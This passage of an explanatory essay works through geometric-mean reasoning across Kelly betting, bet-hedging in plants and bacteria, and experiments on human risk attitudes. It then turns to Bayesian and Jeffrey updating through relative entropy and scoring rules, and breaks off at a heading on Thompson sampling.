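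Garrabrant explains half Kelly by imagining two agents who each hold half of the bettor's money. One trusts the bettor's judgement and bets by the Kelly formula, while the other trusts the market and does not bet. With $100 and the 60% coin, the first agent stakes $10 of its $50. If the coin lands heads, the first agent has $60 and the second still has $50. A Bayesian would leave the money where it is and put slightly more weight on their own judgement next time. Someone who sticks to half Kelly moves $5 from the first agent to the second, so each has $55. Garrabrant thinks this subsidy can be reasonable for people who do not fully trust their ability to update. Beygelzimer and colleagues would instead let the weights change with experience, which guarantees that a bettor who starts with equal weights never loses more than half their money.

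## Geometric mean fitness and bet-hedging

A population grows by multiplication, like the fortune of a gambler who reinvests every win. If each seed of a plant leaves three seeds in one year and an average of half a seed in the next, 100 seeds become 300 and then 150. The arithmetic mean of the yearly growth factors is 1.75, but two years of growth at that rate would produce 306 seeds. The geometric mean is √1.5, or about 1.22, which gives the correct 150.

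When the weather varies at random, a lineage's growth per year gets close to the geometric expectation of its yearly growth factor over many years, by the law of large numbers. The same is true of a gambler's wealth over many bets. Biologists call this expectation geometric mean fitness. *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines *bet-hedging* as a strategy that raises geometric mean fitness while lowering arithmetic mean fitness. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual avoids risk. In diversifying bet-hedging, individuals with the same genes do different things, so that no single kind of year harms them all.

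### Cohen's seeds

The standard example is the ecologist Dan Cohen's model of annual plants, from the 1960s, which *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* takes as its starting point. Each year, some of a plant's seeds germinate and the rest stay dormant in the soil. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves five seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed is still there the next year. If a fraction g of the seeds germinate, the population is multiplied by 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g in a good year and by 1 − g in a bad one. Its geometric mean fitness is

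√((1 + 4g)(1 − g))

The product under the root equals 1 + 3g − 4g², which is largest at g = 3/8.

| Share germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 37.5% | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 1 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Plants whose seeds all germinate have the highest arithmetic mean fitness, but they die out in the first bad year. Their expected number of descendants after ten years is about 9,500 per initial seed, all of it from the 1 in 1,024 chance of ten good years in a row. Plants with 37.5% of their seeds germinating each year multiply about ninefold over five good and five bad years. That percentage is also the Kelly stake for a bet with an even chance of winning at odds of 4 to 1, since a seed that germinates in a good year produces a net gain of four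 seeds.

Some dormant seeds die in the soil, which reduces the benefit of staying dormant. If 20% of them die each year, the best share to germinate rises to about 40%, and the population's growth factor falls to 1.09 a year. If more than about 31% die each year, the population shrinks in the long run whatever share germinates.

### Shared and independent risks

In Cohen's model, the same weather affects every seed. If each seed's success depended instead on its own patch of soil, and half the patches were good every year, a large population whose seeds all germinated would grow by a factor of 2.5 every year, and dormancy would only reduce growth. The arithmetic mean determines growth here because good and bad patches average out within each year, before the yearly factors multiply.

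In 1990, the biologists Steven Frank and Montgomery Slatkin treated both cases as extremes on a scale of how strongly the successes of individuals with the same genes are correlated. In 1996, the economist Arthur Robson concluded that natural selection should make individuals more averse to a gamble whose result they all share than to one with the same odds that each takes separately.

Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, simulated the difference between independent and shared risk with the coin that multiplies a stake by 1.5 or 0.6. Cautious animals each left exactly one offspring, while gamblers had an even chance of leaving an average of 1.5 or 0.6. When each gambler had its own coin, the gamblers increased by about 5% a generation and came to far outnumber the cautious animals. When all the descendants of one animal shared the same flips,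 nearly every line shrank. After 100 generations, one of the original 10,000 lines made up 53% of the survivors, and within 1,000 generations all the gamblers had died out.

Independent risks don't guarantee success either. Collins started another 10,000 runs with a single gambler, which had no relatives whose luck could offset its own. Its descendants failed to spread in about 70% of the runs.

Many real risks are partly shared. Suppose a gambler's chance of the better result is 70% in a good generation and 30% in a bad one, and the two are equally likely, so its overall chance is 50%. A large population of gamblers is then multiplied by 1.23 in a good generation and 0.87 in a bad one. The geometric mean is 1.03, so the gamblers still outgrow the cautious type. If the chances are instead 90% and 10%, the overall chance is still 50%, but the factors are 1.41 and 0.69, the geometric mean is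 0.99, and the cautious type outgrows the gamblers.

The model in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* compares a risky strategy, which yields some fraction b above or below an average, with a safe one, which always yields slightly less than that average. If everyone experiences the same conditions and b is 60%, the risky strategy has a geometric mean of √(1.6 · 0.4), or 0.8 times the average, so a safe strategy wins if it gives up less than 20% of the average. If individuals experience independent conditions and the population is large, it is not worth giving up any of the average for safety.

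Peters argued for maximizing growth on the grounds that nobody can share money with parallel copies of themselves. Collins points out that a gene does have copies, in many bodies at once. If those bodies take separate risks, the average over their outcomes determines how common the gene becomes.

### Counting shares instead of offspring

Alan Grafen argued in 1999 that dormancy need not be a sacrifice for the lineage, even though a germinating seed can expect 2.5 descendants next year and a dormant one only itself. Natural selection depends on an individual's share of the next generation, and a seed that survives a bad year makes up a larger share because few others are left. Collins explains this with imaginary animals that breed either in valleys or on plateaus.

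We can check this by dividing each seed's number of descendants by the population's growth factor and taking the arithmetic expectation. When 37.5% of seeds germinate, the population is multiplied by 2.5 in a good year and by 0.625 in a bad one. A germinating seed's relative success is 5/2.5 = 2 in a good year and 0 in a bad one, which averages 1. A dormant seed's relative success is 1/2.5 = 0.4 in a good year and 1/0.625 = 1.6 in a bad one, which also averages 1.

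| Share of the population germinating | Germinating seed | Dormant seed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 37.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 1.40 |

If too few seeds germinate, a seed does better by germinating, and if too many do, it does better by staying dormant. When the share that germinates gives the highest geometric mean fitness, neither kind of seed does worse than the other. The algebra is the same as in the theorem about Nash bargaining, where dividing each person's utility by its value at the Nash point made that point the one with the largest sum of utilities.

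The geometric and arithmetic criteria agree here because they average different things. *The arithmetic mean of what?* warns philosophers of biology not to assume that the geometric mean is always the right measure of fitness.

The geometric mean can also mislead when a population is small, because it describes growth over a very long run and the population may die out before then. Five bad years in a row would reduce ten of Cohen's seeds to about one if 37.5% germinated each year, but to about three if only 20% did. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* finds that survival also depends on how much the logarithm of yearly growth varies. It cites a model by Weissman and colleagues of two types whose geometric means differ by about 0.01. One type was more likely to take over in populations below about 100, and the other in larger ones.

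### Desert plants and bacteria

The best-known field evidence comes from annual plants in the Sonoran Desert. The ecologist Lawrence Venable compared ten species using 22 years of records, and found that the species whose reproductive success varied most from year to year germinated the smallest share of their seeds. Cohen's model predicts this pattern, but the sample is small and the species differ in other ways. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* presents the plants as a clear demonstration of bet-hedging, and notes that the value of delaying germination also depends on how many seeds die in the soil and on traits that appear later in the plant's life.

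Bacteria hedge in a similar way. In a fast-growing population of genetically identical *E. coli*, about one cell in a million is a "persister" that has stopped growing, according to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*. Persisters do not multiply while conditions are good, but they can survive an antibiotic that kills the other cells and then regrow the population. The new population contains no more persisters than the old one, so the difference between persisters and other cells is not inherited.

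In these examples, bet-hedging had already evolved. Hubertus Beaumont, Paul Rainey and others watched it evolve in a 2009 experiment, which Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011) review in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*. They grew 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, alternating between still and shaken broth. After three days in each, they discarded every colony that looked like the one that had founded the round, however many there were, and started the next round from a single colony of a new type. This procedure imitated an immune system that learns to recognize common bacteria and misses rare ones.

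In two of the lines, the ninth round produced bacteria that switched at random between forming opaque and translucent colonies. The researchers traced one line's history through nine mutations, one for each change of appearance. The last mutation was enough to cause switching even when they put it into the original strain.

The experiment is good evidence that random variety can evolve quickly when uniformity is fatal. It does not directly test Cohen's formula, because the experimenters removed the old type regardless of how well it could grow in the next broth. Only two of the 12 lines evolved switching, and Rainey and colleagues accept that the experiment alone does not prove why. They suggest that discarding the old type favored new types, while restarting from one colony removed the disadvantage of producing badly adapted offspring. In later simulations by Eric Libby and Rainey, switching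 types could spread under a wide range of such conditions, even when they started out rare.

### Did people evolve to be geometrically rational?

Garrabrant conjectures that evolution gave people a similar inclination. Kelly bettors almost surely end up with all the money, so natural selection might favour creatures that behave like them. Garrabrant mentions that people commonly dislike risk and tend to choose options in proportion to each option's chance of success.

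People's dislike of risk is weak evidence that they evolved to hedge bets, because it has other explanations. If a family's tenth cow helps fewer children survive than its first, natural selection would favour caution about cows even when each family's risks are independent. Bet-hedging predicts caution about shared risks, such as droughts and epidemics, but not about a favourable bet on a coin flip that affects only the bettor.

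*Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* describes herders who keep both goats and camels, although goat herds grow three times as fast, even after allowing for the many goats that die in droughts. Herders whose wealth passes a certain threshold switch heavily towards camels. Herds grow by multiplication as the animals reproduce, and a drought strikes all of a family's goats at once. The choice fits a geometric rule, but would also fit an ordinary utility function that levels off.

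The Copenhagen experiment, which compared gambles for fixed sums with gambles for fixed proportions of wealth, can help separate these explanations. The researchers estimated each of the 18 participants' risk aversion on a scale where 0 means maximizing expected money and 1 means maximizing its expected logarithm. The most likely values were about 0.15 for fixed sums and 1.15 for proportions, and every participant's estimate was higher for proportions.

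In each session, someone who maximizes expected money and someone who maximizes its expected logarithm would have differed on only 25 of the 312 choices. According to *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants made the logarithmic choice in 72% of these cases when gambling for proportions and 49% when gambling for fixed sums. The 72% figure supports the growth theory, but the 49% figure suggests that, contrary to the theory's prediction, people gambling for fixed sums had no clear preference for the higher expected sum.

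Doctor and colleagues objected that the analysis treated each choice as if its result were paid out immediately, whereas participants received only a final amount that they could hardly predict. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the experiment with changes that addressed some of this criticism. They published their plan in advance and showed participants a running total that updated after every choice. In each session, participants learned how nine abstract images affected their total and then made 160 choices between pairs of images. The researchers recruited 68 people and analysed the choices of 58.

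| | Copenhagen, 2021 | Repeat, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per session | 312 | 160 |
| Risk aversion, fixed sums | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Risk aversion, proportions | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Participants whose risk aversion rose | 18 | 58 |

In the repeat, the group's 95% ranges were −0.08 to 0.27 for fixed sums and 0.66 to 1.46 for proportions. People who were more cautious in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other.

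These results count against the simplest form of Garrabrant's conjecture, in which people average geometrically whatever the situation. The same people averaged nearly arithmetically when gains added up and nearly geometrically when gains multiplied, and they switched within a single visit. Skjold and colleagues conclude that evolution favoured the ability to adapt quickly to the environment more than it favoured particular utility functions.

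Collins calls the result strong but has several reservations. Images are harder to judge than amounts of money, so participants may have been cautious partly because they were unsure what the gambles were. Collins also reports that payment depended on a participant's share of the points within a changing group of ten, which limits how much anyone can win. This limit could make even someone who maximizes expected payment more cautious, and it probably matters more when totals can multiply.

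A more basic difficulty is that the analysis counts only the money in the game. Imagine a participant with 1,000 kroner in the game and 100,000 in the bank, who is offered a bet that multiplies the game money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The bet lowers the geometric expectation of the game money from 1,000 to about 949 kroner, so it looks bad, but it raises the geometric expectation of the participant's total wealth from 101,000 to about 101,049, so it is good. People who refuse it are not maximizing the growth of their wealth. They seem to apply a rule suited to growth to whatever sum the bet involves, which looks more like instinct than calculation.

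A simpler experiment in Brussels tested for such an instinct. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) showed 81 people the numbers for pairs of gambles with the same arithmetic expectation but different spreads, and asked them to choose. When the gambles were for fixed sums, a visible clock did not affect how often people chose the safer one. When they were for proportions, people with a clock chose the safer one more often than people without. The participants were economics students, and in *The Brussels experiment*, Vanhoyweghen suggests that those who had time to calculate used the expected values they had learned about in class, while the others relied on better intuitions.

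Another interpretation is possible because only the six people with the most money at the end won cash. In such a contest, taking risks can be sensible even if it lowers one's typical result, and the students who took their time may have noticed this. Time pressure also had only a small effect on speed, with median times of 579 and 694 seconds.

These comparisons don't show how closely people follow the Kelly formula when they choose their own stakes. Skjold and colleagues mention an experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey in which people bet repeatedly on a biased coin. On average, people staked about 15% of their money, fairly close to the Kelly stake of 20%, but stakes varied widely between people and from one bet to the next.

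Critics also dispute what such results imply for economic theory. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Matthew Ford and John Kay argue that ergodicity economics repeats the old advice to maximize growth and gives it a new metaphysical justification, and that no general theory of choice can leave out psychology. Eleven researchers, including Peters, replied that the criticism rested on a misunderstanding and pointed to the laboratory results. Ford and Kay maintained in their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their objections remained unanswered. The experiments are evidence against the idea that each person applies one fixed utility function to the money in a game, but they don't show that people care about long-run growth for its own sake.

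### From fitness to choice

Even if people had evolved to average geometrically, it would not follow that they should, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene, and people have other aims. Samuelson's objection to Kelly betting also applies to seeds. Germinating every seed gives the highest expected number of seeds over any number of years, so anyone who cared only about that number would have no reason to hold seeds back. The geometric mean explains why we don't find plants that germinate every seed, but it does not show that maximizing the expected number is a mistake.

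Garrabrant's more modest conclusion is that people are probably better at a way of deciding that they and their ancestors have always practised than at a rule they learned recently. He therefore suggests that they hesitate before switching to arithmetic maximization, even if they think few rounds remain. This is sensible advice about unfamiliar methods, but it assumes that people are already used to maximizing geometrically. In Copenhagen, people gambling for fixed sums came close to the arithmetic rule without any instruction.

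The distinction between shared and independent risks is a more useful guide, because it doesn't depend on what people evolved to do. The coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 was worth accepting for people who each had a separate coin and shared the results. Similarly, a foundation that wants its endowment to keep growing can divide it among 1,000 projects with these returns if they succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on the same harvest, repeating the investment will almost surely ruin the foundation. Each project looks just as attractive in both cases, so the foundation can't decide by examining them one at a time.

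## Bayesian updating as geometric maximization of accuracy

The wealth of Kelly bettors changes in the same proportions as a Bayesian's beliefs. Garrabrant also derived Bayes' rule without betting, by treating probability as something to divide among possible worlds. A world is a complete description of how things might be, and the goal is to maximize the geometric expectation of the probability given to the true world.

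### Beliefs without new evidence

Suppose someone gives three worlds the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These beliefs are their *prior*. If they learn nothing, they should obviously keep it. To get this result by maximization, imagine that chance picks the true world according to the prior. If the person adopts new beliefs Q, the geometric expectation of the probability they give to the true world is

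Q(1)^0.5 · Q(2)^0.3 · Q(3)^0.2

| New beliefs | Arithmetic expectation | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the prior) | 0.38 | 0.357 |
| 1/3 each | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.326 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The prior always has the highest value in the last column. If P is the prior, the geometric expectation for Q divided by the one for P is the geometric expectation of the ratio Q(w)/P(w). This can't exceed the ratio's arithmetic expectation, which is the sum of P(w)·Q(w)/P(w). The P's cancel and leave the sum of Q(w), which is 1. So the geometric expectation is lower for every Q other than P.

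Arithmetic maximization puts all the probability on the likeliest world, so its result depends on how finely we divide the worlds. Suppose we split the first world, which has probability 0.5, according to whether a distant coin landed heads or tails. The probabilities are now 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. The arithmetic maximizer becomes certain of the old second world and rules out the first. The geometric maximizer still gives the two halves of the first world a total of 0.5. Garrabrant calls this property gerrymander resistance, because redrawing the boundaries between worlds doesn't change the result.

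### Conditioning on an observation

Now suppose the person learns that the third world is not the true one. If we require Q(3) to be 0, every choice ties at 0. Garrabrant avoids this by requiring the first two worlds to have a total probability of at least b, and then letting b approach 1:

1. For any b above 0.8, the best choice gives the third world exactly 1 − b, because the prior gives it more than that.
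2. The factor (1 − b)^0.2 is then fixed, so only Q(1)^0.5 · Q(2)^0.3 remains to be maximized.
3. This product is largest when Q(1) and Q(2) divide b in the ratio of their exponents, 5 to 3. The first world gets 0.625b and the second gets 0.375b.

At b = 0.9 the beliefs are 0.5625, 0.3375 and 0.1. As b approaches 1, they approach the values Bayes' rule gives, which are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.

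The third world's 0.2 goes to the other two in proportion to their prior probabilities. Adding 0.1 to each would give 0.6 and 0.4 instead. Garrabrant defends scaling by pointing out that lowering the true world's probability from 0.11 to 0.01 is much worse than lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8, although the difference is 0.1 both times.

Maximizing accuracy geometrically is a needlessly complicated way to compute Bayes' rule, as Garrabrant admits. It becomes useful only if it also handles evidence to which Bayes' rule doesn't directly apply.

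### Relative entropy and Jeffrey's rule

*Relative entropy*, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P and Q are the old and new beliefs, the relative entropy of P with respect to Q is

D(P‖Q) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w)·ln(P(w)/Q(w))

D(P‖Q) is 0 when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. The logarithm of Garrabrant's geometric expectation is the sum of P(w)·ln Q(w), which equals the sum of P(w)·ln P(w) minus D(P‖Q). The first term depends only on the old beliefs, so Garrabrant's method minimizes D(P‖Q).

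The order of P and Q matters. If P is (1/2, 1/2) and Q is (3/4, 1/4), D(P‖Q) is about 0.144 and D(Q‖P) is about 0.131. Most earlier work on updating minimizes D(Q‖P), which uses the new beliefs as weights. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this rule the Infomin Principle, and philosophers often call Garrabrant's version *inverse* relative entropy.

Infomin gives Bayes' rule without taking a limit. If Q assigns probability 0 to the third world, then D(Q‖P) equals the relative entropy of Q with respect to (0.625, 0.375, 0), plus the constant ln(1/0.8). D(Q‖P) is therefore smallest when Q is (0.625, 0.375, 0), which is the Bayesian posterior.

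Both methods also give the same result for uncertain evidence, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey studied. Someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may become 70% confident that it is green without becoming certain of anything. *Jeffrey's rule* gives each group of worlds its new total probability and keeps the proportions within each group. If evidence raises the first two worlds' total from 0.8 to 0.9, the new probabilities of the three worlds are 0.5625, 0.3375 and 0.1. These numbers also appear as an intermediate step in Garrabrant's derivation of Bayes' rule.

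Both directions give this result because relative entropy is the sum of two parts. The first measures the change in the groups' totals. The second is the average change in the proportions within groups, weighted by the old totals in D(P‖Q) and by the new totals in D(Q‖P). Candlelight evidence fixes the totals, so the first part can't be reduced. With either set of weights, the second part is at its minimum, 0, if the proportions stay the same.

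*Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) disputes that this agreement supports minimizing relative entropy. When evidence only sets lower limits on the new probabilities, minimizing relative entropy gives a different answer from the one the paper derives as correct. The paper concludes that the method's agreement with Jeffrey's rule is a fluke.

### The Judy Benjamin problem

The two directions give different answers when someone learns a conditional probability. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen 1981) takes an example from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas: Blue Headquarters, Blue Second Company, Red Headquarters or Red Second Company. An officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she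 is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area. The problem is to find what probability she should now give to being in Blue territory.

Most people answer 1/2, since the officer seems to have told her nothing about whether she is in Red or Blue. Infomin gives Blue a probability of about 0.53. Let r be Judy's new probability of being in Red. Within Red, her beliefs must change from (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4). Infomin measures that change as 0.131 and weights it by r, so Judy can reduce the total by lowering r slightly. The total is smallest at r = 1/(1 + e^0.131), or about 0.467, which leaves 0.533 for Blue. Garrabrant's direction measures the same change as 0.144 but weights it by the old probability of Red, which is fixed at 1/2, so Judy has no reason to change r and Blue stays at 0.5.

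| Probability of Headquarters if in Red | Blue, by Infomin | Blue, by Garrabrant's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.533 | 0.5 |
| 7/8 | 0.578 | 0.5 |
| 99/100 | 0.654 | 0.5 |

Under Infomin, a figure of 1/4 would also raise Judy's probability that she is in Blue to 0.533. Before the officer finished speaking, she would know that any figure except 1/2 would make her more confident that she is in Blue. Van Fraassen joked that she must be indulging in wishful thinking.

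Van Fraassen credited a serious defence of Infomin to the philosopher P. M. Williams. If the officer's figure is 1, Judy learns that she is not in Red Second Company. Bayes' rule then leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3. The Infomin column rises smoothly towards 2/3 as the figure approaches 1, but the other column stays at 0.5 for every figure below 1 and then has to jump to 2/3.

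The jump shows that Garrabrant's limit is ambiguous. The probability of Blue approaches 2/3 if we force the probability of Red Second Company towards 0, but 1/2 if we force the probability of Headquarters, given Red, towards 1. Both procedures rule out the same area, so the result depends on how we describe the evidence as it approaches certainty.

*A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (Douven and Romeijn 2009) showed that minimizing inverse relative entropy keeps the probability of Blue at 1/2, and rejected Williams's defence. In its example, Sarah hopes to have drinks at a hotel and learns that if it rains, this will be impossible. If she only rules out the combination of rain and drinks, Bayes' rule lowers her probability of rain, but nobody would think rain less likely for that reason. *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad 2019) replied that Sarah also learns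 that something, such as a wedding party, will prevent drinks indoors. If she thinks this has nothing to do with the weather and conditions on it as well, her probability of rain stays the same.

The reply suggests handling Judy's case by asking how likely the officer was to send that message. If the message was equally likely whether she was in Red or Blue, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2. Grove (2013), in *Probability Update*, argued along these lines that ordinary conditioning is enough and agrees with intuition. This requires a larger set of possibilities that includes what the officer might have said. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) reports that conditioning in such a larger space leaves each of the two Blue areas at 1/4.

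Infomin still has defenders. Anubav Vasudevan's *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) interprets it as a kind of charity towards the informant. *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* describes this charity as assuming that the report leaves out nothing relevant, but then proposes a different interpretation. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that intuition, properly examined, favours the shifted answer.

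1/2 is not always the right model either. Eva and colleagues imagine a scientist, Lena, who is confident that an experiment will have a certain result. She believes that all her theories make the result unlikely, until an assistant corrects a calculation and tells her that one of them makes it very likely. She should surely become more confident in that theory, but minimizing inverse relative entropy leaves her confidence in it unchanged. Eva and colleagues propose that Lena first decide whether the news counts for or against the theory, add this as a constraint, and then minimize. Her confidence then moves in the right direction, but only because she chose the direction beforehand. Douven and Romeijn considered similar cases and concluded that choosing the right update rule may be an art.

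### Learning that two things are independent

Garrabrant was more interested in evidence that X and Y are independent. Someone might inspect how a process works and find that nothing connects X with Y. Or X might be a person's choice and Y a fact about their parents, which the choice can't affect. Garrabrant proposes maximizing the same geometric expectation as before, but only over beliefs that make X and Y independent.

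If X and Y are independent under the new beliefs, Q(x, y) is a product a(x)·b(y), and its logarithm is ln a(x) + ln b(y). The expected logarithm is then the sum of one term that involves only a and another that involves only b. Maximizing each term is the same problem as the one without new evidence, where the best choice was to keep the old probabilities. So X and Y each keep their old probabilities, and we multiply these to get the probability of each combination.

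Suppose a school-leaver is deciding whether to go to university and doesn't know whether their birth parents went:

| | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both the school-leaver and the parents | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Only the school-leaver | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Only the parents | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The overall probability of going stays at 0.5 for the school-leaver and 0.6 for the parents. Under the old beliefs, the school-leaver's deciding to go would have raised the parents' probability from 0.6 to 0.8. Under the new beliefs, it stays at 0.6, which is correct if the question is what the choice would cause. Infomin would also make the two events independent, but it would change their overall probabilities to about 0.504 and 0.622 for no evident reason.

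It is less clear that the product is the right response to *evidence* of independence. Suppose the old beliefs came from giving equal credence to two theories. In the first, choices and parents are unconnected, and the separate probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4. In the second, they are strongly connected, and the four combinations have probabilities of 0.68, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.18. These average to the old beliefs in the table. By Bayes' rule, someone who then learns that the first theory is true should adopt 0.3 and 0.4, not 0.5 and 0.6. Garrabrant's update is reasonable for someone without such theories, or who wants a simpler set of beliefs or a counterfactual. As with the officer's message, someone who knows more about where the evidence came from should use that knowledge.

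### Combining hypotheses

The same method can turn credences in several hypotheses into beliefs about the world. Suppose we give 60% credence to a forecaster who says the chance of rain is 80%, and 40% to one who says it is 30%. We draw a forecaster according to our credences, draw the weather from that forecaster's probabilities, and maximize the geometric expectation of the probability we gave to that weather. The two nested geometric expectations again reduce to one, in which rain has the exponent 0.6·0.8 + 0.4·0.3 = 0.6. We therefore do best by giving rain a probability of 0.6, the ordinary weighted average of the two forecasts.

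The geometric method recommends an arithmetic mixture because it takes the geometric average of our accuracy, not of the forecasters' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling instead takes a weighted geometric mean of the forecasts and rescales it so that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, which gives rain a probability of about 0.62. We would get the same result by minimizing the average relative entropy in Infomin's direction.

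So far the method has given the same result as a simple mixture, but it also works when some hypotheses don't specify every probability. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally. One gives sun 0.5, rain 0.3 and snow 0.2. The other gives only a 90% chance of rain or snow. We can't average their probabilities of rain, because the second hasn't given one, but we can still score the second forecaster's statement by the total probability we give to rain or snow. The exponents are 0.3 for sun and 0.7 for rain or snow. The first forecaster alone determines how to divide the 0.7, so sun gets 0.3, rain 0.42 and snow 0.28.

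Combining forecasts can also give strange results when the forecasters leave outcomes out. If one forecaster says only that snow has a 60% chance, and the other says only that sun has a 40% chance, the best combination gives snow 60%, sun 40% and rain 0%. This matches both forecasts, but it rules out rain, which neither forecaster mentioned. If we also gave 1% credence to a third forecaster who considers all three equally likely, the chance of rain would rise to about 5%, but with much less credence it would stay close to zero.

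Garrabrant agreed that such zeros are bad, but thought they might be an extreme case of the reasonable principle that a world should get probability only if some hypothesis requires it. The method also guarantees that any event to which a hypothesis assigns a probability gets at least that probability times our credence in the hypothesis. For example, if we have 10% credence in a forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance, rain gets at least 5%. Garrabrant also suggested that we update the credences and hypotheses rather than the combined beliefs, so that a zero in the combination need not be permanent. Even so, someone who had to bet on rain would be using a zero that no evidence supports.

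### Could another score do the same work?

Garrabrant's method maximizes the expected log score (the logarithm of the probability given to the truth). As the first derivation showed, the log score is *strictly proper*, meaning that everyone expects their own probabilities to score better than any others.

Among scores that depend only on the probability given to the true world, only a logarithmic score makes people keep their priors when they learn nothing. Suppose that a person who gave the true world a probability of q receives f(q) points, where f is a smooth function. For people to keep their priors, moving a little probability from one world to another must not raise the expected score, so p·f′(p) must be the same for every world, where p is that world's prior probability. With three or more worlds, this can hold for all priors only if f′(p) is a constant divided by p, which makes f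 a logarithm up to its unit and zero point. This answers the earlier question about "harmonic rationality" for beliefs. Someone who maximized the harmonic mean of the probability given to the true world would move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) without having learned anything. The argument doesn't apply to money or utility, where there is no comparable starting point that people ought to keep.

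A score is *local* if it depends only on the probability assigned to the true world. Not everyone thinks scores must be local. The *Brier score*, which meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts, adds up the squared errors for all the worlds, so lower scores are better. If the first world is true, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, while (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) scores 0.375. The log score treats the two as equally good because both assign 0.5 to the first world. Like the log score, the Brier score is strictly proper.

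Maximizing the arithmetic expectation of accuracy also supports Bayes' rule. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) cites an argument from expected utility by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. Consider someone who plans in advance what to believe after each possible observation. The plan's expected score is an average over the observations. If the score is strictly proper, the expected score for each observation is best when the person adopts the probabilities conditional on that observation. The best plan is therefore to update by Bayes' rule, and the argument doesn't depend on logarithms or products.

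Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, reached Bayes' rule from the Brier score in another way. They leave the excluded worlds out of the expectation altogether. But if we follow Garrabrant's route instead, keeping all the worlds in the expectation and forcing the third one's probability towards 0, the Brier score gives a different answer:

| | Leave the third world out | Force its probability towards 0 |
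|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.625, 0.375 |
| Brier score | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.6, 0.4 |

In the last cell, the two remaining worlds each gain 0.1. This is the additive update again, which isn't gerrymander-resistant. If we split the first world into equal halves, three worlds share the spare 0.2 equally, and the halves total 0.633 instead of 0.6. Leitgeb and Pettigrew see no problem in the mismatch between the columns, because ruling out a world and lowering its probability are different kinds of learning.

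With uncertain evidence, the additive update has worse consequences. Levinstein gives an example in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*. You are 95% sure that a car behind a door is blue rather than red, and 0.05% sure that ghosts exist. You consider the two questions unrelated. A glimpse of the car then makes you 99% sure that it is red. Jeffrey's rule leaves your opinion about ghosts unchanged. Under the additive update, "red car and ghosts" gains as much probability as "red car and no ghosts", so you end up about 47% sure that ghosts exist. Levinstein concludes that we should reject the Brier score, whereas Leitgeb and Pettigrew had concluded that Jeffrey's rule is sometimes wrong.

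Eva and colleagues used Levinstein's side of this dispute to argue for Garrabrant's direction of relative entropy. They consider a large family of measures that compare new beliefs with old ones through the ratios Q(w)/P(w). Every member of the family gives Jeffrey's rule, but only inverse relative entropy also minimizes expected inaccuracy under a strictly proper score. Infomin also gives Jeffrey's rule but lacks this advantage. The argument takes Jeffrey's rule for granted, so it will not persuade someone who rejects that rule.

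Wroński's *In Good Form* (2018) recommends inverse relative entropy for updating but defends the Brier score as a measure of inaccuracy, arguing that norms for beliefs at one time and norms for changing them may need different justifications. Levinstein finds such a division ad hoc, because it means caring about one kind of accuracy in one's present beliefs and another in one's future beliefs.

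## Thompson sampling and probability matching

Thompson sampling follows from maximizing the geometric expectation of the probability of choosing the best action. The same maximization, applied to the probability assigned to the true world, gives people a reason to keep their prior beliefs. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for medical trials, in which doctors have to learn which treatment is better while treating their patients as well as they can.

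### The algorithm

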